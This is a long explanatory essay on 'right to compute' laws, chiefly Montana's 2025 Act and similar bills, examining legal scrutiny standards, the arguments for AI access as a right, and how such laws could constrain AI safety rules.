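# AI access as an individual right and its effect on safety regulation

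## What it means to claim a right to computing power and AI models

The right to compute is a claimed individual right to own and use computing hardware, software and artificial intelligence (AI) models for lawful purposes. Montana was the first American state to put it into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Legislators in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina have introduced similar bills.

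Many AI safety proposals would limit computing power and AI models or attach conditions to them. They may specify who can train a very large model, who can rent thousands of chips, or what a developer must do before release. A legislature ordinarily needs only a sensible reason for such a rule. Once legislators have declared the thing it restricts to be a right, the effect on the rule depends on what kind of right they created, who holds it and against which government, and how closely a court will examine the government's reasons.

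### Owning, renting and subscribing

"Compute" is the industry's word for processing power, the chips that supply it, and the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. The think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every five and a half months. Developers can estimate how much calculation a training run will need before it starts, which makes compute a convenient trigger for regulation. A compute threshold is an amount of training calculation above which legal duties apply. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a general threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union's AI Act has one of 10^25. A good gaming computer's graphics card, performing perhaps 10^14 operations a second, would take about 30,000 years to reach the American threshold.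 The thresholds so far have affected companies with data centres rather than people using home computers.

Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall copies from other people's machines.

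One way to get access to an AI model is to download an open-weight model and run it on a capable computer of one's own. Someone who does this doesn't need anyone's continued consent. To stop them, a government would have to restrict the sale of the chips, the publication of the weights or the use of the computer itself.

People who rent computing power are more exposed to outside control than people who own chips, because the cloud provider can see how much capacity they use and can switch it off. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) treats this as an advantage for regulators, since controls on rented compute are more precise than limits on chip purchases and let officials suspend access at any time. It proposes that providers check the identity of their largest customers, roughly as banks do.

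Most people use AI in a third way, through a company's website or programming interface, and hold neither chips nor weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to pull two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from users worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Fable 5 came back the next month (The Next Web, 2026). In the meantime, users' only fallback was a different model.

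A right to compute is easiest to picture for the owner of a machine, and it is less clear how far it extends to people who use machines they don't own. Montana's Act covers government restrictions on the use of computational resources by their "owner or invitees" but does not define "invitees". A cloud customer might count as one, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot subscriber would.

### What kind of right, and whose

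Advocates mean a negative right, a right against interference. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue that lawful computing should be presumed free until the government justifies a restriction. They write for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for right-to-compute laws. The Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute moves forward in other states* likewise describes access to computing as an extension of existing rights, which government should protect, not grant as a privilege.

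An entitlement to compute would oblige somebody to supply chips or a model, just as a defendant's right to a lawyer obliges the state to pay for one if the defendant cannot. Montana's Act creates no such obligation. It also does not bind private companies. Only a "government entity" can infringe the right, so a cloud provider that turns a customer away has not infringed it. In this debate, "access" means that the state does not interfere with people who can already pay.

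Constitutional and statutory rights also differ in durability. A constitutional right limits the legislature, and removing it takes a further amendment, while a later legislature can change or repeal a statutory right by majority vote. Montana's right is statutory. The Act includes a legislative finding that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression "embody the notion of" a fundamental right to own and use technological tools, but courts ultimately decide what a constitution contains. In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon first proposed a constitutional amendment and then a bill. The House killed the amendment, and the bill went to interim study in 2026 without becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

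The campaign mostly describes the right as belonging to individuals. Barkley and Chinault's leading example of an infringement is a family whose home server is "too powerful to run without special approval". Yet they also want the law to state that "people and organizations" may own and use computational tools. The core sentence of Montana's Act refers to the fundamental rights of "citizens", a word the Act leaves undefined, and American courts have long allowed corporations to assert property and speech rights. Whether companies hold the right matters because the rules most often discussed apply to them, and they have the money and motive to sue. In November 2026 a local AI company sued the city of Missoula over new zoning restrictions on data centres, according to Volheim (2026), *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*.

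### How hard a court looks

American courts review some laws more strictly than others. They apply rational basis review to most regulation of business and property, upholding a law if there is any conceivable legitimate reason for it. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court applied this standard to an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices accepted that the requirement might often be needless and wasteful, but they upheld it because the legislature could have had a health reason in mind.

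Under intermediate scrutiny, which is stricter, the government must show that its rule serves an important interest and does not burden much more activity than that interest requires. A city ordinance limiting the volume of outdoor amplified music is the sort of rule that passes. It affects musicians' expression, but it applies whatever they play, and residents have a real interest in quiet.

Suppose the city now limits the volume of only one genre. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a rule that singles out content in this way. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it burdens the right no more than its purpose requires. The legal scholar Villasenor (2023) uses both music ordinances as examples in *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an essay for Scientific American, and concludes that the general noise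 rule is constitutional and the single-genre rule is not.

Montana's core sentence uses the language of strict scrutiny almost word for word. Hedger, policy director of the technology trade association NetChoice, also reads New Hampshire's bill, which has the same wording, as a strict scrutiny standard. If a state barred anyone from training a model above some compute threshold without a permit, its lawyers would need only to point to a plausible worry about very large models under rational basis review. Under strict scrutiny, they would need evidence that the danger is real and that training compute is a good enough indicator of it, and they would have to explain why a milder rule, such as a duty to report, would not be enough. This evidence is hard to get because much of the concern about advanced AI is about harms that have not happened yet.

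Supporters of the right want governments to have to justify restricting it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, said in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that the right "reverses the burden of proof" and makes innovators innocent until proven guilty. But governments win some cases under strict scrutiny, and legislators can make winning easier by listing in advance the interests that count as compelling. Montana's list includes preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes. It doesn't include catastrophic misuse of a very capable model, but the list is open-ended and a court could add it.

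Opponents of AI regulation also use preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* summarises a draft that a bipartisan pair of US House members released in June 2026. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Preemption invalidates a rule however good the reasons for it, whereas a rule that burdens a right survives if the government can justify it.

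A state law can also preempt local law but not federal law, so Montana's Act would not have helped a Montanan who lost access to Fable 5 in June. It does constrain towns and counties. Vanderby (2026) reports in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* that, according to local officials, the Act is severely limiting the public's power to regulate unpopular development.

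### Where the claim came from

The right to compute draws on an older idea, "freedom to innovate". In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, Thierer (2016) treats the central question of technology policy as whether the makers of a new technology must get officials' approval before they develop and release it. He argues that experiments should go ahead by default, and that anyone who wants a precautionary rule should carry the burden of proof. He allows exceptions after a strict comparison of benefits and costs. The book recommends this attitude to policymakers, whereas a right to compute would turn much the same attitude into a rule that judges can enforce.

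In 2023, advocates of this right began to face specific proposals to limit or regulate AI development. That March, thousands of people, many of them AI experts, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley then proposed a licensing regime for AI, which Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* endorsed. Biden's order, which included compute thresholds, followed in October. The running list of publications kept by Thierer (2022) reflects this change. An essay from May 2023 warns of a coming battle over "computational control", and one from September says the senators are escalating a "war on computation".

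Some opponents of licensing did not want a new right either. *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both*, an essay from about the same time, argues that licences would leave start-ups dependent on the data centres of a few very large companies. The essay expresses sympathy for calls for new digital civil rights but says they "could backfire and paralyze real innovators".

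The exact origin of the phrase "right to compute" is uncertain. In the R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, Thierer claims to have advocated such a right, in a broad sense, for 34 years. However, no title in the running list, last updated in April 2025, contains the phrase. The closest match is a passage in the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) that lists a "freedom to compute" alongside the freedoms to code and to innovate. Two articles from the autumn of 2023 do use the phrase in their titles. Villasenor's article asks whether the First Amendment confers such a right and leaves the question open. "The Right to Compute" appeared three weeks later and was written by Stephen Cobb, who later started the advocacy site Right to Compute and drafted a model policy.

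Cobb, who had lived in New Hampshire as part of the Free State Project, a libertarian migration movement, gave Ammon the idea for the constitutional amendment. Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had led the passage of a law protecting cryptocurrency mining in 2023. Pluribus News traces the movement for a right to computing power to campaigns over cryptocurrency and, before that, over access to cryptography. Ammon objected mainly to Biden's order, and Cobb mainly to SB 1047, a California safety bill for the most powerful models. By the time Montana's Act became law in April 2025, President Trump had rescinded the order and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047.

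Other rules have taken their place, and some of the older proposals are still in circulation. The kinds that a right to compute could affect are these:

- duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which California, New York and Illinois have enacted, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes
- licences or permits for training or releasing a model, usually above a compute threshold
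- identity checks on the customers of cloud providers
- limits on publishing model weights
- risk-management or shutdown requirements for AI systems that control critical infrastructure

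## The arguments for a right of access and the objections to them

Governments restrict useful things such as cars and medicines by licensing drivers and deciding which medicines companies may sell. Supporters of a right to compute therefore have to explain why restricting computing should require a stronger reason than restricting other useful things. They offer five main arguments, based on property, free expression, the burden of proof, the dangers of concentrated power, and equality.

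### Property

Owning a computer ordinarily includes the freedom to use it for lawful purposes, and training or running an AI model is one way to use it. A government that limits AI models therefore limits what people do with their own property, and it should have a good reason. Montana's legislators relied partly on this reasoning in the *Legislative findings* (2025) of the Montana Code Annotated.

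Ownership has never included a freedom to endanger other people. A car owner needs a licence to drive on public roads, and a landlord has to follow the fire code before any fire has started. American courts usually uphold such rules if there is any plausible reason for them, as the Supreme Court did with Oklahoma's restrictions on opticians. Someone who uses a home computer to hunt for security flaws in a hospital's network is also using private property, but the hospital's patients carry the risk. Ownership is a reason for government to leave people alone, but that reason applies equally to cars and buildings, so it doesn't explain why computers deserve more protection.

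Barkley and Chinault reply that the right would leave laws against harmful conduct untouched. A driver who breaks a traffic law while following Google Maps still gets a ticket, and a person who steals online still commits theft. They want the state to punish the harmful act rather than restrict the tool. This reading also gives some meaning to the phrase "lawful purposes", which limits the right in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025). If lawmakers could make any computing unlawful by banning it, the right would protect nothing, so the phrase presumably means purposes that are lawful whatever tool a person uses.

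Punishment after the fact is a good way to deal with fraud and theft, where the damage is limited and the police have someone to arrest, but a poor way to deal with something like the release of an engineered virus, which no punishment could repair. Governments control who can buy explosives rather than relying on murder laws alone. The property argument also gives little support to a right of access for the many people who use AI on machines they don't own.

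### Expression and thought

The argument from expression covers those people too. Its premise is that the rights to speak and think freely are worth little without the tools of the day. People now write, learn and communicate with computers, so restricting computing restricts speech and thought. The campaign site Right to Compute compares compute with the printing press, and describes a hypothetical country that protects free speech only for the unaided voice, with no right to publish or to use a telephone. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Barkley similarly argues that a computer, like the abacus and the slide rule, amplifies human cognition.

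Villasenor had already raised the main difficulty in the essay for Scientific American. Writing the software for a driverless car may be expressive, but when the car runs that software to steer through traffic, the computation is purely functional, and laws about it don't restrict anyone's freedom of speech. Much of what worries AI safety researchers, such as a software agent breaking into a bank, is functional in the same sense. The comparison with thought also has a weakness. Freedom of thought can be nearly absolute because a thought does nothing to other people until the thinker acts on it, whereas AI agents send messages, run code and spend money. The comparison therefore becomes weaker as a model does more on its user's behalf.

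Villasenor also notes that artists could reply that a cap on AI computation would have far more than an incidental effect on expression, because generative AI commonly produces writing, images, music and video. This is persuasive against a general ban on models, but less so against a limit on frontier training, which would leave writers and artists with every existing model. Such a limit looks more like the city's rule on the volume of outdoor music than its rule against one genre, because it hinders some expression for reasons unrelated to content.

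### The burden of proof

Nobody can predict which uses of a new tool will turn out to be valuable. Requiring permission stops valuable uses along with dangerous ones, and the people who would have benefited never find out. So innovators should be free to go ahead, and government should have to justify stopping them. Thierer's phrase "innocent until proven guilty" summarizes this argument. Barkley and Chinault give the example of a Japanese bakery owner whose attempt to solve a checkout problem ended up helping cancer patients.

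Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has developed the legal side of the argument. In Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, he attacks rational basis review with a story in which a boss orders the sales staff to write all their letters by hand. An employee appeals to the vice-president, with evidence that this wastes time and that letters get lost. The vice-president accepts that the boss is acting on a hunch, but thinks up reasons for the order (fewer cybersecurity problems, better writers, less stress from email) and upholds it.

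Frazier says judges review most state economic laws in the same way. He adds that legislators have an incentive not to gather evidence, because a record would give the court something to examine. Montana's standard would force them to produce evidence. In the podcast *Should AI Laws Be Subject To A Higher Standard?*, Frazier and Cotton (2026) discuss why other states might follow Montana. Both have a stake in the campaign. Kendall Cotton founded the Frontier Institute, which brought the idea to Montana, and Frazier is a senior fellow at Barkley and Chinault's Abundance Institute.

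The story fairly shows how lenient the test can be, but judges aren't the legislature's superiors in the way the vice-president is the boss's. They defer on economic questions because voters elect legislators to settle them. Frazier's complaint also applies to every thinly justified law, including the one about opticians. He singles out computing because it has become basic to expression and business, so his argument relies on the argument from expression. His remedy also goes further than the problem requires. If judges are inventing reasons, the solution is to make legislators give their real reasons and some evidence for them. Intermediate scrutiny does roughly that without requiring a compelling interest.

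A more serious objection is that the risks of AI grow with its capability. Freedom by default works well when early mistakes are small and people can learn from them, as when an app crashes and its developer fixes it. But a good safety record for one generation of models is weak evidence that a much more capable generation will be safe. If government has to prove the danger before it acts, it may not have that proof until people have been harmed, and those people may never have agreed to the risk.

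In his essay for the James Madison Institute, Barkley answers that waiting until everyone fully understands computing would mean years or decades of uncertainty, which could crush innovation. He also argues that a rule against harmful conduct stays useful longer than a technical limit that fixes today's assumptions in law. He has a point there, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold covers different models over time. He and Chinault concede that the thresholds in California's SB 1047 were meant for only the largest developers, but say the bill would have made it easier to regulate at any threshold later.

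That worry is about what a future legislature might do, but strict scrutiny would also block a rule that applied only to the largest developers. A law could require more proof for a ban than for a modest condition such as a safety test, but the sentence in Montana's law sets one demanding standard for anything that counts as a restriction.

### A check on power

AI gives power to whoever controls it, and people with unchecked power tend to abuse it. Rules that restrict AI to approved users therefore create their own danger, while citizens with their own AI can resist governments and compete with companies. Two writers have recently made this argument in terms of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms.

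Boyle (2025), in *The Right to Bear Technology*, observes that the Second Amendment is the only amendment to grant Americans a right to a specific piece of technology. Katherine Boyle works at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. In Boyle's account, the First Amendment declares what the country stands for, the Second is how Americans enforce it, and technology in general is now the "enforcement layer" for American rights. The essay does not mention AI or make a legal argument. Boyle accepts that most technology has no specific constitutional protection and describes the right to it as part of the national ethos.

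Boyle's history is mostly about arming the state. Lockheed built the Polaris missile in Silicon Valley, and the Defense Department bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits in 1965. An industry that serves the national interest strengthens a country against its rivals, but it doesn't obviously protect citizens from their own government.

The gun-rights group Open Source Defense makes the more direct case in *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, written after Anthropic's Fable model returned from 20 days of being unavailable to the public. The group accepts that AI is dangerous but denies that this is a reason to regulate it. It argues that people invoke the First Amendment because that is the only mainstream way to tell the government to leave them alone. In its view, the Second Amendment fits better as technology becomes more dangerous, because it is based on the idea that dangerous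 technology should be in many hands and that the good results will take care of the bad ones. The group wants people to have rights to create, sell, buy and possess AI on the same basis.

The gun analogy avoids Villasenor's problem with driverless cars, since a gun doesn't have to express anything. But it assumes that wide possession makes a dangerous thing safer on balance, and Open Source Defense's main evidence for this is the internet, which was disruptive, lightly regulated and, in its view, hugely beneficial. That is only one case, and a model that could help someone make a weapon could, at worst, do more harm than the early web. A right to own AI would also extend to future models, which may be more capable, whereas a rifle's capabilities don't change. Few supporters of gun rights think those rights cover missiles, so applying the analogy means deciding which models are like rifles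 and which are like missiles. That requires the sort of capability threshold that the campaign opposes.

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that defence would keep up with attack. In his thought experiment, one person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their own systems and everyone would be safer than today. He points to open-source software, where more flaws are found because more people can inspect the code, and to the AI company Hugging Face, which used open models to fix vulnerabilities after a security incident.

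Zuckerberg's own proposals suggest that equal access isn't enough. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can secure critical systems early. Defenders need this head start because an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a water company may take months to update its equipment. Biological threats are harder still to defend against, since a software update can't protect people from them. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging this risk. He recommends controls on dangerous materials and faster development of cures, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear, though some of the harm would have happened by then.

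His answer on misuse is also in tension with the idea of a check on the state. To contain criminals, Meta wants the defenders, including the police and the military, always to have more computing power and sometimes better models. A citizen's AI is then a limited check on the government. It could still help in a courtroom, where rules restrain the stronger side and a good argument can win, but it would help much less against surveillance or force.

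A right of access against government would also do nothing to limit the power of private companies. Goodman (2026) objects in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Zuckerberg would let technology companies decide who uses it. Supporters can answer that customers can leave a company but cannot opt out of policing, and that licensing would strengthen the same few companies. Both points have some force, but if companies hold the right, the largest developers would be among the first to gain from it, while a family with a home server would gain protection against a rule that is still mostly hypothetical.

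### Equal access

The campaign answers the charge that it serves big business by appealing to equality. If AI becomes a large advantage in work and public life, a law that reserves it for a few approved users would put everyone else at a permanent disadvantage. A right to compute would forbid such a law. *Right to Compute* accuses AI companies, safety activists and governments of wanting to limit access to a "trusted circle". It predicts that the circle would abuse its position and that other people would be unable to compete or defend themselves.

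Most people who go without AI lack the money or skills to use it. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes between a model's availability and its accessibility. Anyone may download an open-weight model, but it is of little use to people who lack the hardware or technical knowledge to run it, or whose language it handles badly. Paying customers also run short. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, describes paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and finding that it refuses queries for hours or even days once the allowance runs out. Five times the allowance costs $100 a month, which O'Malley can't comfortably afford. If AI becomes as useful as its makers hope and computing stays expensive, how much intelligence people can use will depend largely on how much they can pay.

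Supporters reply that freedom of the press was worth having even though it never came with a free printing press. Prices can fall and competitors can appear, while a legal ban keeps everyone out at any price. This is reasonable, but it justifies something less than equal access, since the financial barrier remains. Easier access also carries risks. Solaiman points out that a closed model with a simple interface reaches bad actors along with everyone else. For example, the person behind the Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 had used ChatGPT.

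### Access as an entitlement

Other writers want government to supply access. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, calls for a publicly funded minimum called the Token Floor. Tokens are the snippets of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. Congress would set up a fund, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers, and every American would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a charge on the largest AI companies or from the existing fund that subsidises broadband. His example is a taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas, whose landlord and insurer both use AI against her while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges.

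Frazier can consistently hold both positions, because limiting what people may run is different from paying for what they can't afford. But the two positions need different kinds of government. Under the Token Floor, officials would certify AI providers. People could still use uncertified models at their own expense, but those who depend on the subsidy would be using providers the officials had approved.

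OpenAI has its own version of a right of access. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, its head of policy, Lehane (2025), compares AI with electricity and clean water and says useful free tools should be widely available. He excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems" and ties the right to testing and evaluation. A government could therefore honour OpenAI's "Right to AI" while strictly controlling the most capable models, the kind of control that campaigners for a right to compute want to prevent. The idea also suits OpenAI because it already gives most of its users a free service. In *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, a critic in Tech Policy Press notes that SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, would have created a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups.

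Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) suggest in *Access to Generative AI* that a technology changes from a privilege to a right once people without it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. Whether access to AI meets this test is partly an empirical question, and access to a basic chatbot could meet it long before access to the newest model does.

Goodman would start with the computers themselves. She wants cloud companies to serve customers without discrimination and disclose how they allocate capacity. She also suggests that new data centres set aside some capacity for schools, charities and local governments, much as American cable companies once had to provide public-access channels. These measures could conflict with a right to compute, because a rule that reserves part of a data centre for schools restricts what the owner may do with its computers. If companies hold the right,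 the owner could demand that the state prove the rule serves a compelling interest.

The right of access conflicts most sharply with the view that the public should govern AI. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) draw on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's argument that residents have a collective right to shape their city. They claim a similar right for everyone affected by AI to help set its goals and decide which risks are acceptable, through local councils and public audits. Merely using AI services is the lowest of their four levels of participation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) extends the idea to the systems that cities use to assess neighbourhoods and risk. If a town voted to keep local employers from using an AI hiring system, Mushkani and colleagues would see the residents as exercising a right, while Montana's Act would require the town to show that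 it wasn't infringing one.

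## What right-to-compute laws and bills say

Montana's Right to Compute Act is four printed pages long, and about half of that is definitions. Legislators in other states have copied its wording closely, including at least one mistake.

### The central sentence

The Montana Legislature opened the Act with five "whereas" clauses, which create no rights or duties but can help a court interpret the rest of it. In one, the legislature acknowledges that industry leaders worry that some applications of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". In another, it says that governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions, "some of which may infringe" rights to property and free expression.

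The Montana law's findings base the right on the state constitution. The operative sentence comes after them and covers government actions that limit the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources. The clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression" follows, set off by commas, and the sentence ends by holding such actions to a strict test of necessity and narrow tailoring. The Montana Code Annotated reproduces the sentence unchanged.

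The clause between the commas is ambiguous. Suppose a county limits how many servers a resident may run at home. On a broad reading, the legislature has declared that every restriction on computing infringes fundamental rights, so the county must justify its limit as soon as someone challenges it. On a narrow reading, the strict test applies only to restrictions that actually infringe those rights, and the resident must first persuade a judge that the server limit does. The Act would change little on the narrow reading, because American courts already closely scrutinize laws that burden fundamental rights.

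The comma and the word "which" favour the broad reading. So do the findings, which state that "any restrictions" on computing must pass the test and don't mention infringement. But the preamble states only that some restrictions may infringe, and judges prefer interpretations that give every clause some effect. The broad reading seems to fit the text better, but it leads to strange results because the Act counts so much as computing.

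### What the right covers

"Computational resources" are "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure", digital or analog, that help people compute, store, send, create or use information. The definition's examples include hardware, algorithms, sensors, networks, cryptography and machine learning. It covers a gaming computer, a rented server, a photocopier, a security camera and almost certainly the weights of an AI model. Read literally, it also covers a filing cabinet. It has no size threshold, so a data centre with 100,000 chips has the same protection as a laptop.

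The definition of "government entity" is about as wide, covering the state, its counties, cities, towns and other political subdivisions, and any branch or department of government. The Act therefore applies to agency rules, local ordinances and the legislature's own statutes, though a later legislature can amend the Act. It would also seem to apply to a school district that bans phones in class, since the ban restricts the use of privately owned computing hardware. On the broad reading, the district would need a compelling interest. Few judges would want to apply strict scrutiny to a classroom phone rule, and the narrow reading would let them avoid it.

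A "government action" includes any law, regulation, policy, condition, test, permit or administrative practice. "Test" and "permit" are important for AI safety because they cover compulsory evaluations before a model's release and licences to train one. However, the Act applies only to actions that restrict the "common or intended use" of the resource. Clusters of AI chips are meant for training models, so a limit on training would qualify. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model may be a use its developer never intended, and a state could argue that the Act doesn't protect it.

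The Act doesn't define "lawful purposes". The phrase refers to what the user is trying to do, not the harm that could result. A company that trains a model to sell as a research assistant has a lawful purpose even if the model turns out to be able to help someone design a pathogen.

### Which interests count as compelling

The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

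- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility under AI control develops a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances, such as excessive noise, from data centres

The list omits both catastrophic misuse and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its operators cannot stop. The item on infrastructure comes closest to covering loss of control, but it recognises an interest only in the facility having a policy, which is much weaker than an interest in people being able to take back control.

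The omissions don't rule out a safety rule, because the definition "is not limited to" the four examples. A lawyer defending a rule about engineered pathogens could quote the preamble's concession about public health, and preventing mass deaths is an extremely compelling interest. The government would find it harder to prove that its particular rule is necessary, which it must do even when the interest is listed. A law requiring every chatbot company to check its users' identities might well reduce fraud, but a court could still strike it down if a milder rule would work.

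### The duty on infrastructure and the missing remedy

The Act places one duty on private parties. Anyone who uses a "critical artificial intelligence system" to control critical infrastructure, even in part, must develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". The operator must consider a recognised framework when developing the policy, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The operator doesn't have to file the policy with anyone, and the section sets no deadline or penalty. It also doesn't expressly require the operator to follow the policy.

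The Act also leaves unclear which systems the duty covers. A system is "critical" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase the Act never defines. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, software that opens the gates of a dam might not count as critical. The Act also excludes systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" and chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content.

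None of the Act's seven sections specifies who may sue over a violation or what a court may order. The Montana Legislature placed the Act in a chapter of the code on state agency actions that affect private property. The first part of that chapter, the Montana Code Annotated's *Private Property Assessment Act* (2015), has a section on suits to invalidate agency action, but the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) confine that part to land, water and other environmental matters. Someone whose computing the state restricts would therefore have to sue under another law.

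### How Montana's text changed

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was stricter on operators when Senator Zolnikov introduced it. That version required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Operators also had to have a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to test and review that plan every year. Both requirements would have helped people deal with a loss of control.

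Zolnikov himself requested the change. The Montana Legislature's committee amendment replaced the shutdown capability and annual testing with the policy written after deployment, limited the duty to "critical" AI and added the exclusions. The list of compelling interests had included being able to shut down the AI's control and put people back in charge, and the amendment changed that item to the facility developing a policy. If a state agency later required a shutdown switch at power plants, an operator could argue that legislators had considered this interest and removed it from the list. The agency would reply that the list is open-ended, and that legislators may have wanted a lighter duty in this Act without ruling out a heavier one in another.

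Two later edits helped governments a little. The Montana Legislature's second version required a compelling interest "in public health or safety" and counted a "fee" as a government action, but the enacted text omits this wording. Montana governments can now rely on other interests that involve protecting the public, such as privacy. They may also find it easier to charge data centres a fee, although a court could still treat the ordinance imposing it as a government action.

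Several published accounts describe the discarded text as law. In a 2026 post urging Michigan to follow Montana, the Mackinac Center praises the Act for requiring a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, and quotes the "public health or safety" wording. Lee and Castro, in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* for the Center for Data Innovation, also write that the Act requires human operators to be able to take over in an emergency. Montana Free Press' bill tracker, *Senate Bill 212* (2025), still includes "requiring shutdowns" in the signed bill's title. The mistake makes the Act look more balanced than it is. A Michigan legislator relying on the Mackinac Center's post would think that Montana had paired its new right with a working safeguard against loss of control.

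### The model act and the bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that drafts model bills, has published its own version of Montana's Act. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counts five right-to-compute measures in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, and attributes most of them to ALEC's model. Idaho legislators considered a different kind of bill, which would have banned most regulation aimed at AI.

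| Measure | Whom it binds | What a restriction must satisfy | Duty on AI-run infrastructure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | State and local government | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Risk management policy after deployment | Law since April 2025 |
| ALEC model | State and local government | Same as Montana | None | Template for legislators |
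| New Hampshire HB 1124 | State and local government | Same as Montana | None | Interim study, May 2026 |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | Any law or regulation | Right "shall not be infringed"; no unreasonable burdens | None | Dead, January 2026 |
| Ohio HB 392 (June 2026 text) | State agencies and local government, but not the General Assembly | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Risk management policy before deployment or within a reasonable period after it | Out of committee; no House passage by August 2026 |
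| South Carolina H. 4657 | State and local government | Same as Montana | Same as Montana | Sent to committee, January 2026 |
| Virginia HB 1521 | State and local government | Strict scrutiny and least restrictive means | Policy, annual review and annual attestation | Put off by committee, February 2026 |
| Idaho SB 1067 | State and local government | No test; a ban on laws that constrain AI | None | No action after February 2025 |

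ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* is Montana's final text without the infrastructure duty. It even repeats a stray space that Montana's drafters left before a closing quotation mark when they deleted "in public health or safety" from a defined term. ALEC also kept the listed interest in risk management policies for infrastructure, so a state that adopted the model would recognise an interest in something it doesn't require. ALEC instructs states to place the law with their rules on regulatory takings, under which an owner can claim compensation when regulation goes too far. That suggests ALEC sees the right mainly as a property right.

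South Carolina's drafters seem to have worked directly from Montana's Act, because their bill includes the infrastructure duty that ALEC left out. Their main change was to adopt the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country. The South Carolina and Ohio bills both repeat Montana's reference to an AI standard called "ISO/IEC 4200". This is almost certainly an error for ISO/IEC 42001, the number in Virginia's bill.

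#### New Hampshire

The New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1124* (2026) bases the right to compute on the state constitution's right to privacy as well as on property and expression. It also largely removes the ambiguity found in Montana's central sentence. Under the bill, no government entity may restrict private computing "or otherwise infringe upon" a person's rights without meeting the strict test, and the word "otherwise" implies that a restriction is already an infringement. The bill also widens the right by dropping the term "government action" from the operative sentence. It still defines the term by reference to "common or intended use", but that limit no longer has any effect.

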